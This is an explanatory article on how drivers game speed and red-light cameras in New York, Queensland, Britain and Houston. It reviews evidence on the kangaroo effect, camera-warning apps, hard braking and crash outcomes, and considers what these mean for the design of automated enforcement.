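# How drivers game traffic cameras, and what this means for the design of automated enforcement

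## How camera enforcement works and why drivers respond to it

Automated enforcement uses cameras or sensors to detect traffic offences, and the penalty follows by post with little or no police involvement at the roadside. Speed cameras are the most familiar form. Other cameras record vehicles that cross a stop line on red or, in places such as the Australian state of Queensland, drivers holding a phone. Cameras can issue far more penalties than police officers can. New York City's speed cameras produced 5.9 million notices in 2023, according to the city Department of Transportation's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024). In the first nine months of 2025, they produced nearly 65 tickets for every speeding ticket from a police officer, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Data Analysis* (2026).

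Governments install traffic cameras chiefly to reduce deaths and injuries, which is the target outcome. Cameras can't measure that outcome, so they record a measured behaviour instead, such as speed at one point or a phone visible in a hand. Improving the measured behaviour usually improves the target outcome, because slower cars leave more time to react and hit less hard. But drivers can also game the cameras, which here means changing the measured behaviour, or the record of it, without a matching improvement in the target outcome.

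### From offence to penalty

Camera enforcement starts with choosing a site. A fixed camera stays in one known place, while operators move a mobile camera between sites, usually in a vehicle or trailer. New York State law limits New York City's speed cameras to 750 school zones, each within a quarter mile of a school, and directs the city to favour places with a record of speeding or crashes. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) found that officials ranked streets using police crash data and GPS speeds from the city's own vehicles. Under Queensland Government's *Types of speed cameras and red light cameras*, a fixed camera site must have had at least five speed-related crashes in five years or have a high potential for crashes. The state has up to 3,500 approved mobile camera sites, and Queensland Police Service's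 *Photographic Detection Devices* (2024) requires officers to take their sites from a computer-generated schedule.

Putting cameras where people crash is sensible, but it also makes their locations easy for regular drivers to learn. Queensland posts warning signs ahead of its fixed cameras and publishes its list of mobile camera sites. Drivers can get much of the remaining information from their phones. *I probably feel slightly more invincible* (Truelove, Nicolls and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2025) cites a count of 73 apps that can warn drivers of enforcement ahead.

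The next step is sensing. New York's cameras use radar and laser. A red-light camera in Queensland photographs a vehicle that crosses the stop line after the light has turned red. An average-speed camera, which Queensland calls point-to-point and other places call section control, calculates speed from the time a vehicle takes to travel between two points. The Queensland Government also checks each speed recorded by its camera trailers by calculating distance over time from two images of the vehicle. The stretch of road a sensor covers determines how long a driver must comply, from an instant for radar to several minutes for a long average-speed section.

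Speeding doesn't always trigger enforcement. New York's cameras record a vehicle only when it exceeds the limit by more than 10 mph, so a car doing 35 in a 25 mph zone leaves no record. That is a lot of leeway, since NYC DOT estimates that a pedestrian is twice as likely to die when hit at 30 mph as at 25. In Queensland, the police commissioner sets the tolerance, which should be uniform across the state at any given time. A driver who works out the threshold can drive just below it.

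The system then has to connect the vehicle to a person. Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) software can read the plate from camera images, and the plate must match a registration record. In New York, a contractor called Verra reviews events first and discards those in about 80 categories, including fire engines and obstructed plates. City technicians review the rest. When the Comptroller's auditors checked 195 of Verra's discards, they judged 12 clearly wrong and could not substantiate another 11. Ghost plates (altered, false or missing ones) also interfere with this step.

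The notice goes to the registered owner. New York's cameras don't photograph the driver, and the owner is liable no matter who was driving. According to the Queensland Revenue Office's *About fines in Queensland*, an owner there has 28 days to pay, dispute the fine in court, or name another person as the driver. If the office accepts the nomination, it withdraws the first notice and sends a new one to the named driver.

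### Two penalty systems

New York charges $50 per camera violation, regardless of the car's speed or past violations, plus up to $25 for late payment. The owner gets no demerit points (drivers who accumulate a set number lose their licence), and insurers may not raise premiums because of camera tickets. A police officer's ticket for a first speeding offence costs $90 to $600, plus an $88 surcharge, and adds points to the driver's record.

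Queensland's speeding penalties rise steeply with speed. In the Queensland Government's *Demerit points schedule*, they range from A$345 and one demerit point for driving less than 11 km/h over the limit, through A$518 and three points for 11 to 20 km/h over, to A$1,986 and eight points for more than 40 km/h over. Holding a phone while driving carries a fine of A$1,295 and four points. A driver who accumulates 12 points within three years risks licence suspension.

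So the two places reward different evasions. Passing a ticket to a cousin saves a New York owner $50, while passing on a three-point offence may save the licence of a Queensland driver who already has nine points. But New York's flat fine has almost no effect on a small group of repeat offenders. Streetsblog NYC counted 14,707 vehicles with 16 or more speed-camera tickets in 2025, less than 1% of all violators, and half of those vehicles had unpaid fines in judgment. Robbins (2026) reported in *Even More New Yorkers Are Driving Like Absolute Sociopaths* that the group was growing sharply by October 2026.

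New York State has since passed a law aimed at repeat speeders. The city's programme to put speed-limiting devices in their cars should start in 2027, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Automatic Speed Enforcement Archives*, but it needs a city bill. Kuntzman (2026) complained in *Cycle of Rage* that a majority of council members had not yet signed on to the bill in late November.

### The deterrence model

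The standard account of why penalties work comes from the economist Gary Becker in 1968. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, state its condition: a penalty deters when its expected cost exceeds the expected benefit of the offence. Write $b$ for the benefit of speeding, $p$ for the chance of detection and $F$ for the penalty. The driver offends when

$$b > pF.$$

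Drivers respond to $p$ as they perceive it. Truelove and colleagues note that deterrence researchers have considered this perceived certainty the most important predictor of illegal driving, ahead of severity. A driver's perceived $p$ can vary with place $x$ and time $t$, and this variation is enough to make gaming possible. The condition becomes $b > p(x,t)F$, which can be true on one street and false on the next.

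Suppose a commuter drives ten one-mile stretches a day, and speeding on each saves time worth 50 cents. (The figures are invented, apart from New York's $50 fine.) Each stretch has a one-in-ten chance of having a camera that day, and the commuter doesn't know which ones do. The expected fine for speeding is 0.1 × $50 = $5 a stretch, ten times what speeding is worth, so the commuter keeps to the limit for all ten miles. Now suppose a phone app shows the commuter every camera, and the number of cameras stays the same. Speeding now brings a certain $50 fine on stretches with cameras and no fine elsewhere. On an average day the commuter slows for one stretch, speeds on the other nine, pays no fines and comes out $4.50 ahead. Raising the fine to $500 wouldn't help, because the commuter speeds only where there is no chance of being fined.

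If the app is unreliable, the fine regains some of its deterrent effect. Suppose the app misses one camera in twenty. A stretch with no warning then has about a 0.55% chance of having a camera (0.1 × 0.05, divided by 0.905). The commuter still speeds when the fine is $50, because the expected fine is only 28 cents, but a $100 fine raises it to 55 cents, which is enough to stop the commuter from speeding.

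Real drivers fit the model only loosely. In July 2022 Queensland raised its fines in every speed band, but raised points only for offences 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, from one to three. Gauriot and Wisniewska compared drivers whom fixed cameras recorded in the 150 days on either side of the change. In the band with extra points, the share who offended again within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 34.8%. They found no clear fall in the other bands, though fines there had risen by 41% to 68%. Ignorance of the higher fines is unlikely to explain this, since these drivers had just received one by post. Drivers may mind points more than money, but the comparison can't fully separate the two effects, because the band with extra points also had the steepest rise in its fine, from $183 to $431. These drivers had also sped past a camera with warning signs in front of it, so many of them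 were presumably not weighing the penalty at the time.

Stiffer penalties also make evasion more worthwhile, an effect the simple condition leaves out. One theme from Truelove and colleagues' focus groups was that drivers use warning apps more as penalties rise. After the Queensland reform, fines per mobile camera fell, but Gauriot and Wisniewska could not tell whether drivers had slowed down in general, drivers had got better at spotting cameras, or there had been fewer hours of enforcement.

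The probability of detection, $p$, can vary by time as well as by place. Until August 2022, the law kept New York's speed cameras off at night and at weekends, so $p$ was zero in those hours and drivers could know it. Of 143 fatal crashes in camera zones in 2021, 66 happened while the cameras were off. Nights are more dangerous anyway, so drivers exploiting the schedule don't account for all of those crashes. But in the year after the cameras began running around the clock, injuries in the newly covered hours fell by 7.6% at camera sites, while they rose by 1.4% at comparison sites.

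### When the numbers come apart

New York's statistics show how far measured behaviour can differ from the target outcome. Daily violations per camera fell by 94% between 2014 and 2023, which NYC DOT presents as proof of the programme's "enormous efficacy". The fall shows that fewer people speed past cameras, but drivers could produce the same figure by slowing down for good or by braking for the camera and then speeding up again.

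The injury figures are more modest and more informative. On stretches where the city installed cameras in 2022, injuries and deaths fell by 3% between 2021 and 2023, while on comparison stretches they rose by 11%, a gap of 14 percentage points. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025) reports that a separate long-term study of the 2019–2021 expansion found a 14% reduction in crashes. These declines could not be expected to reach 94%, because speeding is a major factor in only about a quarter of the city's traffic deaths.

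The comparison stretches are a bit awkward, though, because they lie on the same streets as the cameras, more than a quarter mile away, and how drivers behave away from the cameras is in dispute. If drivers speed up there to make up lost time, injuries on those stretches rise and the cameras look more effective than they are. If the cameras slow traffic along the whole street, they look less effective than they are.

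### Five kinds of response

Drivers can respond to a camera by complying everywhere, complying only under observation, hiding the act, defeating identification or attribution, or removing the camera.

Authorities want drivers to comply everywhere. NYC DOT spreads its cameras widely so that drivers who think there could be one anywhere "are discouraged from speeding everywhere", and Queensland tells motorists to expect monitoring "anywhere, anytime". Truelove and colleagues interviewed 58 Queensland drivers who used warning technology, and some treated an alert as a reminder to check their speed. Drivers who cruise at 9 mph over the limit also adjust their speed all over town, but they do so to stay under the camera's threshold and are still speeding.

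Some drivers comply only while they are being observed. In the kangaroo effect, for example, they slow down just before a speed camera and speed up after it. Most of the interviewees who admitted to speeding or using a phone said they would probably start again once past the enforcement. Other drivers hide the offence, which works much better for phone use than for speeding because a phone can be kept out of the camera's view. Others avoid being identified or held responsible by using ghost plates or falsely naming someone else as the driver. The camera still records the offence, but either no one is penalised or the wrong person is.

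People remove cameras through both crime and politics. Queensland fits its camera trailers with alarms and all-round CCTV to deter thieves and vandals. New York's programme depends on state legislators. According to Streetsblog Empire State's *Automated Enforcement*, they renewed it in June 2025 to run through 2030, but they could decline to renew it in future.

These responses do very different amounts of harm. When a driver slows well before a camera at a dangerous junction and speeds up on an empty road beyond it, the junction still gets the protection it needed. The empty road is as risky as it was before, so the only loss is that the camera didn't make it safer. Much the same is true when a driver puts a phone down for a few hundred metres.

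Other responses create new dangers. Drivers who brake hard because they notice a camera late, or stop suddenly at an amber light, can surprise the driver behind. The focus groups suggested that drivers adjust more safely when an app warns them early than when they spot the camera at the last moment. A driver who holds a phone lower to hide it probably looks further away from the road.

Hiding a driver's identity doesn't directly cause crashes, but it shields the drivers enforcement most needs to reach. NYC DOT found that vehicles with more than 20 camera violations in a year were five times as likely as an ordinary driver's vehicle to be in a crash that killed or severely injured someone. An unreadable plate keeps such a vehicle from being identified as a repeat offender, and falsely naming someone else as the driver can let the real driver stay licensed.

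## Slowing down only near the speed camera

Drivers can usually spot a fixed speed camera before they reach it. Britain has painted its fixed cameras bright yellow since 2002 and puts warning signs within a kilometre of them. According to *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (Tang, 2017), the paint is partly meant to stop drivers braking abruptly. But it also makes it easy for drivers to obey the limit for a few hundred metres around the camera and break it everywhere else, which is known as the kangaroo effect.

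This costs very little time. Slowing from speed $v$ to speed $u$ over a distance $d$ adds

$$d\left(\frac{1}{u}-\frac{1}{v}\right)$$

to the trip. Suppose a driver likes to do 70 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Dropping to 50 for the 200 m around a camera costs about 4 seconds (14.4 seconds instead of 10.3), plus a little for braking and accelerating. Holding 50 for 2 km costs ten times as much, about 41 seconds. The camera records 50 km/h either way, so as far as fines go, the driver who behaves for the whole 2 km gives up another 37 seconds for nothing.

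### The V-shaped speed profile

When drivers slow down only near a speed camera, a graph of their speed against distance looks like a V with the camera at the bottom. Researchers can measure this pattern with naturalistic driving studies, which use in-car cameras and GPS to record volunteers' everyday driving.

In their master's thesis, *Influence area of speed cameras* (2018), Srinivas and Sringeri Manjunath Swamy analysed speeds recorded near cameras in the UK and Poland. At nine fixed cameras in the UK, average speed fell by 3.1 km/h before the camera and rose by 3.2 km/h after it. The drop ranged from 1.1 to 7.8 km/h across the sites. At the median site, drivers began slowing 182 m before the camera and had finished speeding up 166 m after it. At two Polish cameras, the dip was similar, at 3.6 km/h.

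Drivers more than four seconds behind the car ahead, who could choose their own speed, slowed by 4.4 km/h, while those following more closely slowed by 2.9 km/h. Where two fixed cameras stood on the same road, drivers slowed at each one. The sample is limited, though, and at a few sites almost all the recordings came from one driver.

The dip was much smaller in Curitiba, Brazil. For *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior* (2024), Amancio, Gadda and colleagues put equipment in 32 drivers' own cars and recorded 992 trips. They excluded every pass in which traffic, a signal or a turn might have set the driver's speed, which left 116 trips by 13 drivers past 16 cameras. Average speed was 50.9 km/h shortly before the camera, 50.2 km/h beside it and 51.6 km/h shortly after it.

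In a GPS study by Amancio and colleagues, drivers slowed by 0.7 km/h, or about 1.4%, near the camera and left slightly faster than they arrived. The researchers call the speeding up a "compensation effect", on the theory that drivers are making up for lost time, but such a small change is weak evidence for this. The GPS logged speed once a second, and the tests treated the three or four readings from each pass as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Even so, the dip only just reached significance (p = 0.046). On uphill roads, drivers were fastest beside the camera, which is very unlikely to be an effect of the camera.

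Curitiba's cameras may be effective even though drivers slow down only slightly near them. The limit on these streets was 60 km/h, and nearly everyone was already under it. The streets also have the city's densest camera enforcement, and Amancio and colleagues suggest that drivers hold a steady speed because there could be another camera ahead. A shallow V can therefore mean either that drivers ignore the camera or that they have slowed down along the whole road. Its depth measures how unevenly drivers comply, so researchers need speeds from before the camera was installed to learn how much it slows drivers.

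*Data Enforced* (Abdelhalim, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) used speeds reported by vehicles all along a stretch of DC 295, a freeway in Washington, DC. A driver who slowed only at the camera would have changed these figures less than speeds measured at the camera itself. Between the year before the camera was installed and the year after, the mean speed fell from 53.0 to 50.5 mph and the 99th percentile fell from 72 to 61 mph. The limit is 50 mph and the camera tickets drivers going faster than 61 mph, so the fastest drivers slowed a great deal, but only to the ticket threshold. The study covered a single site and had no comparison road.

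Cameras may even increase speeding further down the road. *Do speed cameras reduce speeding in urban areas?* compared traffic 200 m past cameras in Brazil with traffic on similar roads without cameras. Amancio and colleagues, citing this study, report that 40% of drivers were over the limit past the cameras, compared with 33.6% on the other roads. But cities tend to put cameras where people speed, so traffic on the camera roads may have been faster to begin with.

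### Crashes near the camera and beyond it

Tang conducted the largest British study of how slowing down only near cameras affects crashes. It covers 2,548 fixed cameras, more than 70% of those in Great Britain, installed from 1992 onwards. Tang counted the collisions that police recorded within 500 m on either side of each camera.

The difficulty was finding a fair comparison. National guidelines sent cameras to stretches with at least four fatal or serious collisions and eight injury collisions per kilometre in the previous three years, so ordinary roads wouldn't do. Simple counts before and after installation can also flatter a camera, a problem that Thorpe and Fawcett (2017) take up in *Do speed cameras really save lives?*, because a site picked after a bad run tends to improve anyway. Tang's solution was to compare sites that had just received a camera with sites that would receive one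 later. The model is

$$E(\text{accidents}_{it}) = \exp(\alpha_i + \theta_t + \gamma T_{it} + \dots),$$

where $\alpha_i$ stands for whatever is permanently dangerous about site $i$, $\theta_t$ for the national trend in year $t$, and the dots for local conditions such as population and traffic. $T_{it}$ is 1 once the site has a camera and 0 before that. The camera then changes accidents by a proportion $e^{\gamma}-1$.

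Across the main versions of this analysis, accidents fell by 17% to 39%, serious injuries by 28% to 55% and deaths by 58% to 68%. In Tang's preferred version, which uses only the three years before and the three years after each installation, they fell by 20%, 31% and 58%.

In one check, Tang added 694 sites that met the crash criteria but never got a camera. The fall in accidents shrank to 9%, although deaths still fell by 53%. Tang argues that accidents at those sites were about to drop anyway, which makes cameras look less effective than they are. But accidents at the camera sites may also have been about to drop. At least one camera critic publicly challenged the paper, and Local Transport Today covered the objections in *Speed camera debate re-opened* (2018).

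Tang's national totals seem less reliable than the percentages. Tang estimates that 1,000 more cameras would prevent about 1,130 collisions and save 190 lives a year, but the figure for lives looks roughly three times too high. The method drops sites that had no deaths in the years studied, so the estimate is based on only 426 sites, yet Tang applies it to every new camera. Spread over all 1,481 sites in the comparison, the same estimate comes to about 55 lives a year.

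Tang also makes an error in the other direction, by overstating the cost of delays to drivers. The analysis counts 1.24 minutes of delay for each passing driver, but that is the time a car takes to cover the whole kilometre around the camera. Slowing down adds only about 12 seconds. Tang's estimated net benefit of £21,000 per camera per year is therefore unreliable, but correcting both errors still gives a net benefit, of roughly £50,000.

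The benefit is also local. Tang estimated the effect separately for each 100 m band out to 2 km from the camera. Most of the improvement came within 500 m, and there was none beyond 700 m. Beyond 1.5 km, collisions, serious injuries and deaths rose slightly, which Tang calls "suggestive evidence" of kangaroo effects.

That evidence is weak. With four outcomes and 13 bands beyond 700 m, Tang ran 52 tests there, and about five would pass the paper's 10% significance threshold by chance. Each band also pools the road on both sides of the camera, although most of these cameras monitor one direction of traffic and drivers speed up only after passing them. The distance is odd too, because the British drivers in the Chalmers thesis had usually finished speeding up within a few hundred metres, so any crashes this caused should start well before 1.5 km. Tang describes the rebound as quite small compared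 with the improvement near the camera.

Older studies that Srinivas and Sringeri Manjunath Swamy cite also show the benefit shrinking with distance from the camera, but without a rebound. In one, injury crashes fell by 25% within 250 m of the camera, by 15% between 250 and 500 m, and by 12% between 500 m and 1 km. Another found a reduction of 46% at 250 m and 21% at 2 km.

Norway's Institute of Transport Economics (TØI) studied cameras installed between 2000 and 2010, comparing the three years before installation with the three years after. It looked at three lengths of road, all starting 100 m before the camera. KSI is the number of people killed or severely injured.

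| End of stretch | All cameras | Cameras installed from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m after the camera | No significant change | KSI result highly uncertain |
| 1 km after | Injury crashes −22%; KSI −24% (not significant) | Injury crashes −32%; KSI −49% |
| 3 km after | No significant change | Injury crashes −9%; KSI −39% |

TØI thinks the newer cameras did better because Norway changed its criteria for choosing sites and followed them more closely. For these cameras, a rough calculation can separate the first kilometre from the next two by assuming that crashes were spread evenly along the road. On that assumption, injury crashes would have risen by about 4% between 1 km and 3 km after the camera, while deaths and severe injuries would have fallen by about a third. Crashes aren't spread evenly, so both figures are uncertain. But one would not expect such a large fall in deaths and severe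 injuries if drivers were doing serious harm by speeding up.

Reviews of many studies have found that cameras reduce crashes overall. Srinivas and Sringeri Manjunath Swamy cite a 2014 meta-analysis by the Norwegian researcher Alena Høye, which estimated that fixed cameras reduce crashes by 20% and the most serious crashes by 51%. For average-speed cameras, the reductions were 30% and 56%. Richard Allsop of University College London had earlier reviewed the British evidence for the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, and concluded that fixed and mobile cameras save lives.

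The newest review, *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* (2026) by Amancio, Gadda and colleagues, covers 94 studies but looks at speeds instead of crashes. It calls the evidence on speed fragmented because researchers measure it in different ways. Some compare a site before and after the camera, some compare roads with and without cameras, and others ask drivers.

The dips in speed look too small to explain the falls in deaths. Amancio and colleagues (2026) cite a World Health Organization estimate that each extra km/h raises the risk of an injury crash by about 3% and of a fatal one by 4% to 5%. On that basis, a dip of 3 km/h should prevent about a tenth of injury crashes and perhaps 15% of fatal ones, far less than Tang's 58% for deaths. The gap may partly be because the dip leaves out any slowing along the rest of the road. Averages also hide larger changes among the fastest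 drivers, who in Washington slowed by 11 mph when the mean fell by only 2.5 mph. The crash studies probably also overestimate the effect, which would explain some of the gap.

### Hard braking

The best-known figures on hard braking near speed cameras come from a press release by Wunelli (2015), a British firm that collects driving data for motor insurers. Wunelli found hard braking at 80% of the cameras it investigated, and said braking there increased sixfold on average. It defined hard braking as a change in speed of at least 6.5 mph within one second, or about 0.3 g, which is enough to throw a bag off the passenger seat.

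Wunelli counted braking events within 50 m of each camera and compared them with events between 50 and 100 m away. It analysed more than 5,500 cameras but published counts for only ten, which it selected partly because braking clustered there. The first site listed, on the M4 in west London, had 57 events in the nearer band and five in the farther one. The data cover three years, so the nearer band averaged about one event every three weeks among the vehicles Wunelli tracked.

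Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The release describes the data as more than a billion miles of driving and, in a footnote, as 8,809 journeys, which would make the average journey over 110,000 miles long.

Even if the sixfold figure is right, Wunelli counted braking, not crashes, and gave no figures from before the cameras were installed. Typical drivers seem to slow gently. In the British recordings that Srinivas and Sringeri Manjunath Swamy used, the average deceleration before a camera was 0.07 m/s², about a fortieth of Wunelli's threshold, though a few drivers could have braked hard without changing the average much.

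Researchers also disagree about how well hard braking predicts crashes. The University of Waterloo's *Speed identified as the best predictor of car crashes* (2019) reports that a team examined 28 million trips and found that speeding was a strong predictor, but could not establish a significant link for hard braking. By contrast, *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure* reports a strong correlation between hard-braking events and crashes on different types of road. The two results may be compatible, because the Waterloo team studied which driving habits lead to crashes, while the other study looked at where crashes happen. A busy junction will have a lot of hard braking and a lot of crashes, whether or not one causes the other.

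Crash counts are better evidence, since they include any collisions that braking causes. The 20% fall in accidents that Tang found within 500 m of a camera already accounts for such collisions. Near 29 cameras in Washington, Abdelhalim and colleagues counted 33 injury crashes in the year before and 23 in the year after, while injury crashes across the city rose by 5.5% in one year and barely changed in the next. The Washington counts are small, but they are consistent with Tang's result.

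Braking near cameras may still reduce their safety benefit. Abdelhalim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which speed cameras greatly reduced every type of crash except rear-end collisions. Tang also found that cameras prevented more crashes over the years, and suggests that drivers had learned where the cameras were and no longer braked in a panic. This explanation fits the pattern, but Tang had no braking data to test it.

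### Apps and pages that reveal cameras

Drivers have to be looking to notice a camera's yellow paint, but an app can warn them earlier and can also reveal mobile cameras. In *Road rule enforcement and where to find it*, Truelove, Nicolls and colleagues (2023) searched the Google and Apple app stores and found the 73 warning apps mentioned earlier. All 73 showed speed cameras, and all but two were free to download. About half let users mark cameras on the map for other drivers, 18% let them mark police, and four offered routes with fewer cameras.

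Many of the apps also help drivers obey the speed limit. Three quarters display it, and 41% alert drivers who exceed it.

The same researchers surveyed 468 Australian drivers, of whom 48% said they had an app that showed enforcement locations. Most of these app users named ordinary navigation apps; 70% had Google Maps, 56% Waze and 46% Apple Maps. App users were more willing than other drivers to exceed the limit by 10 km/h in the next month, but no more willing to use a handheld phone while driving.

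It's hard to tell what the apps contribute to this, because people who already like to speed have more reason to get one. Since Google Maps is on so many phones, answering yes to the question may also partly reflect knowing that the app shows cameras. The researchers recruited drivers through social media and a university psychology course, and measured what drivers said they were willing to do, not what they did.

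Facebook pages where members post the locations of police and cameras serve a similar purpose, except that drivers can check them before setting out. *Police and public perspectives on the use and impacts of technology* (Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 622 Queensland drivers and sorted them into frequent and infrequent users of phones at the wheel. Drivers who used these pages or Apple Maps were more likely to be in the frequent group, but there was no significant difference for users of Waze or Google Maps. All three apps can show enforcement locations, so the Apple Maps result probably has more to do with who uses the app than with its warnings.

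Nobody seems to have measured how the apps affect crashes. Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no data showing that this kind of technology made roads safer or more dangerous. The nearest evidence concerns radar detectors, older devices that pick up police speed checks. Truelove, Nicolls and colleagues cite research linking detectors to more crashes and more speeding, but people who buy them are not a random sample of drivers.

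The warnings could plausibly do some good. Most people rarely encounter a speed check, and an app that keeps pointing them out may convince a driver that enforcement is everywhere. Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues interviewed 15 Queensland police officers, who raised this possibility but also thought the technology could encourage dangerous driving and help people avoid punishment.

There is some evidence from roadside signs that a warning can slow drivers even where there is no camera. Amancio and colleagues' Curitiba paper describes an American study of speeds before and after a camera programme began. The share of drivers more than 10 mph over the limit fell by about 70% where there were both cameras and warning signs, by 39% where there were only signs, and by 16% where there were neither. But a sign without a camera works because drivers can't be sure there isn't one, and an accurate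 app removes that doubt.

Apps add little to the paint and signs that already mark fixed cameras. They matter more for mobile cameras, whose effect depends on drivers not knowing where the cameras are. France, Germany and Switzerland have banned the use of such apps, while the government of New South Wales made one of the 73, which tells drivers when they are entering a mobile camera location.

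## Braking hard at traffic lights with red-light cameras

Drivers often have several seconds to adjust to a speed camera, but only about one second to decide whether to stop when a traffic light turns yellow. A red-light camera makes it much more expensive to enter the intersection too late, so some drivers brake where they would once have driven through. This should prevent some side-on collisions with cross traffic, which crash researchers call angle or right-angle collisions, but it can also cause rear-end collisions.

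### The choice at a yellow light

The usual analysis of this choice goes back to a 1960 model by Gazis and colleagues. A car moving at speed $v$ travels a distance $vt$ during its driver's reaction time $t$, and then another $v^2/2a$ while braking at deceleration $a$. The stopping distance is therefore

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the yellow lasts $Y$ seconds, a car that keeps its speed can reach the junction before red from up to $vY$ away. Every driver can either stop or arrive in time as long as $vY$ is at least $d$. Dividing by $v$ gives the standard formula for the shortest adequate yellow on a level road:

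$$Y = t + \frac{v}{2a}.$$

Suppose a driver is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), takes 1 second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². The car travels 20 m before the driver brakes and another 67 m before it stops, about 87 m in all. Covering that distance at 20 m/s takes about 4.3 seconds, so the yellow should last about that long. If it lasts only 3.3 seconds, the car can cover only 66 m before the light turns red. A driver who is between 66 m and 87 m from the junction when the yellow starts can then neither stop comfortably nor arrive before red. Gazis and colleagues called this stretch the dilemma zone.

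Even 3 m/s² is fairly firm braking, about the level that Wunelli counted as hard near speed cameras. A driver 70 m from the junction would need 4 m/s². A car crosses the 21 m zone in about a second, so on a lane with a car every six seconds, roughly one yellow in six will start while a car is in it.

| Distance when the light turns yellow | Options at 20 m/s with a 3.3-second yellow | What a camera may change |
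|---|---|---|
| Under 66 m | Can arrive before red | A nervous driver brakes anyway, at more than 4.3 m/s² |
| 66 to 87 m | Can't stop comfortably or arrive before red | The driver brakes hard instead of entering up to 1 second after red |
| Over 87 m | Can stop comfortably | The driver stops instead of entering more than 1 second after red |

Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, add fines to this analysis. In a simplified version of their model, the driver keeps going when

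$$T - rpF > A_g - A_s.$$

As in the deterrence model, $p$ is the chance of detection and $F$ is the penalty. $T$ is the value of the time saved, $r$ is the chance that the light turns red before the car arrives, and $A_g$ and $A_s$ are the expected crash costs of going and of stopping.

A camera raises $p$, the chance that a driver who runs a red light gets a ticket, from almost zero to almost one. In Houston, Texas, one junction with a camera produced 17,055 tickets in a year. After the city switched its cameras off, police wrote only 17,282 red-light tickets in a year citywide.

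Houston's fine was $75, while waiting out a red light there took about 30 cents' worth of a driver's time, based on the later estimates in Gallagher and Fisher (2019), an appendix to the same paper. A driver who is sure to miss the yellow therefore saves money by braking, as long as doing so adds less than almost $75 in expected crash costs. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) puts the cost of a rear-end crash without injuries at $11,463. Even a driver who had to pay that full amount would save money on average by braking if it added less than about a 1 in 150 chance of such a crash.

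Nobody works out in one second whether it is better to brake or keep going. Gallagher and Fisher point out that drivers can misjudge the distance on a wet or unfamiliar road, or brake on impulse because they have seen the camera sign.

Stopping a driver in the dilemma zone probably improves safety only slightly. That driver would have entered the junction within a second of the light turning red, and Gallagher and Fisher cite evidence that the vast majority of red-light violations happen before cross traffic would have entered. The dangerous violations come later in the red, from drivers who had room to stop or never noticed the light, and a fine can do little to deter those who didn't notice.

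### What happened when Houston removed its cameras

Houston installed cameras at 66 junctions in 2006 and 2007. In November 2010 its residents voted by 53% to 47% to remove them, and the city switched them off immediately, though it briefly turned them back on in 2011 during a contract dispute. Gallagher and Fisher (2020) used the vote to test the cameras' effects.

Removing cameras is a better test of their effect than installing them. Houston seems to have chosen its sites largely on crash numbers from 2003, an unusually bad year at those junctions, and crashes there were already falling before the first camera arrived. Gallagher and Fisher looked at the 66 most dangerous junctions of 2003 in San Antonio, a city that never had cameras. By 2010, crashes at those junctions had fallen by about half, much as they had at Houston's camera junctions. After the referendum, however, Houston switched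 off every camera at once, regardless of how crash numbers had been changing at each junction.

The researchers used police crash records with map coordinates from 2003 to 2014 to count crashes within 200 feet of a junction. They mainly compared 32 camera junctions with 47 Houston junctions that never had a camera but had similar traffic and crash histories, over the three years before the vote and the four years after it. They left out junctions within half a mile of a camera, where drivers might also have changed their behaviour. The model resembles the one Tang used for British speed cameras, but estimates the effect of removing cameras rather than installing them.

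Morel (2020) reports in *You don’t have to put on the red-light cameras*, a summary for the American Economic Association, that angle collisions rose by about 26% and all other collisions fell by 19% after the cameras were removed. Angle collisions are less common, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. In the 2019 appendix, the estimated change in total crashes is −4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.70), and most of the fall in other collisions came from rear-end crashes, which dropped by about a quarter. Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the cameras had reduced total accidents or injuries.

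Drivers could have hidden a benefit of the cameras by keeping their good habits after the cameras were removed, but this seems unlikely to explain much. Gallagher and Fisher cite research at eight junctions elsewhere, where red-light running fell by 67% in the months after cameras were installed but was back to about its old level a year after they were removed.

The shift from one type of collision to the other is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. When Gallagher and Fisher used a broader sample of 57 camera junctions and 390 others, angle collisions didn't change after the cameras were removed, while other collisions fell by 15%. When they matched junctions on crash records from before the cameras were installed, angle collisions rose by 10% and others fell by 9%, but neither change was statistically significant.

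The estimate for total crashes varied less across these alternative samples, staying between −3% and −10%, and was never significant. One worry about the main sample is that three quarters of the camera junctions were on frontage roads (the roads that run alongside highways), compared with 4% of the comparison junctions. When the sample included only frontage-road junctions, the estimated fall in total crashes was 6%.

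Even so, a study of 79 junctions can't rule out a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for total crashes, calculated from the p-value, runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of nearly 20%. If the cameras had prevented one crash in ten, this study would probably not have detected it.

### The case for the cameras

Houston's police reached a different conclusion. They compared crashes at the former camera junctions in 2010–2014 with those in the four years before. Total crashes had risen by 116% and major crashes by 84%, according to CityLab's *Why Red Light Cameras Have Big Safety Benefits But Little Support*. But the police did not use comparison junctions or adjust for citywide trends. In Gallagher and Fisher's raw counts, crashes also rose by a similar amount towards 2014 at camera junctions in Dallas, where the cameras were still running.

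Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein of Rice University make a stronger case in *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*. They modelled monthly collisions on each road leading into 50 junctions between 2003 and 2009, adjusting for weather, season and the general decline in crashes. Roads with a camera for the full three years had about 28% fewer collisions than the model predicted without one.

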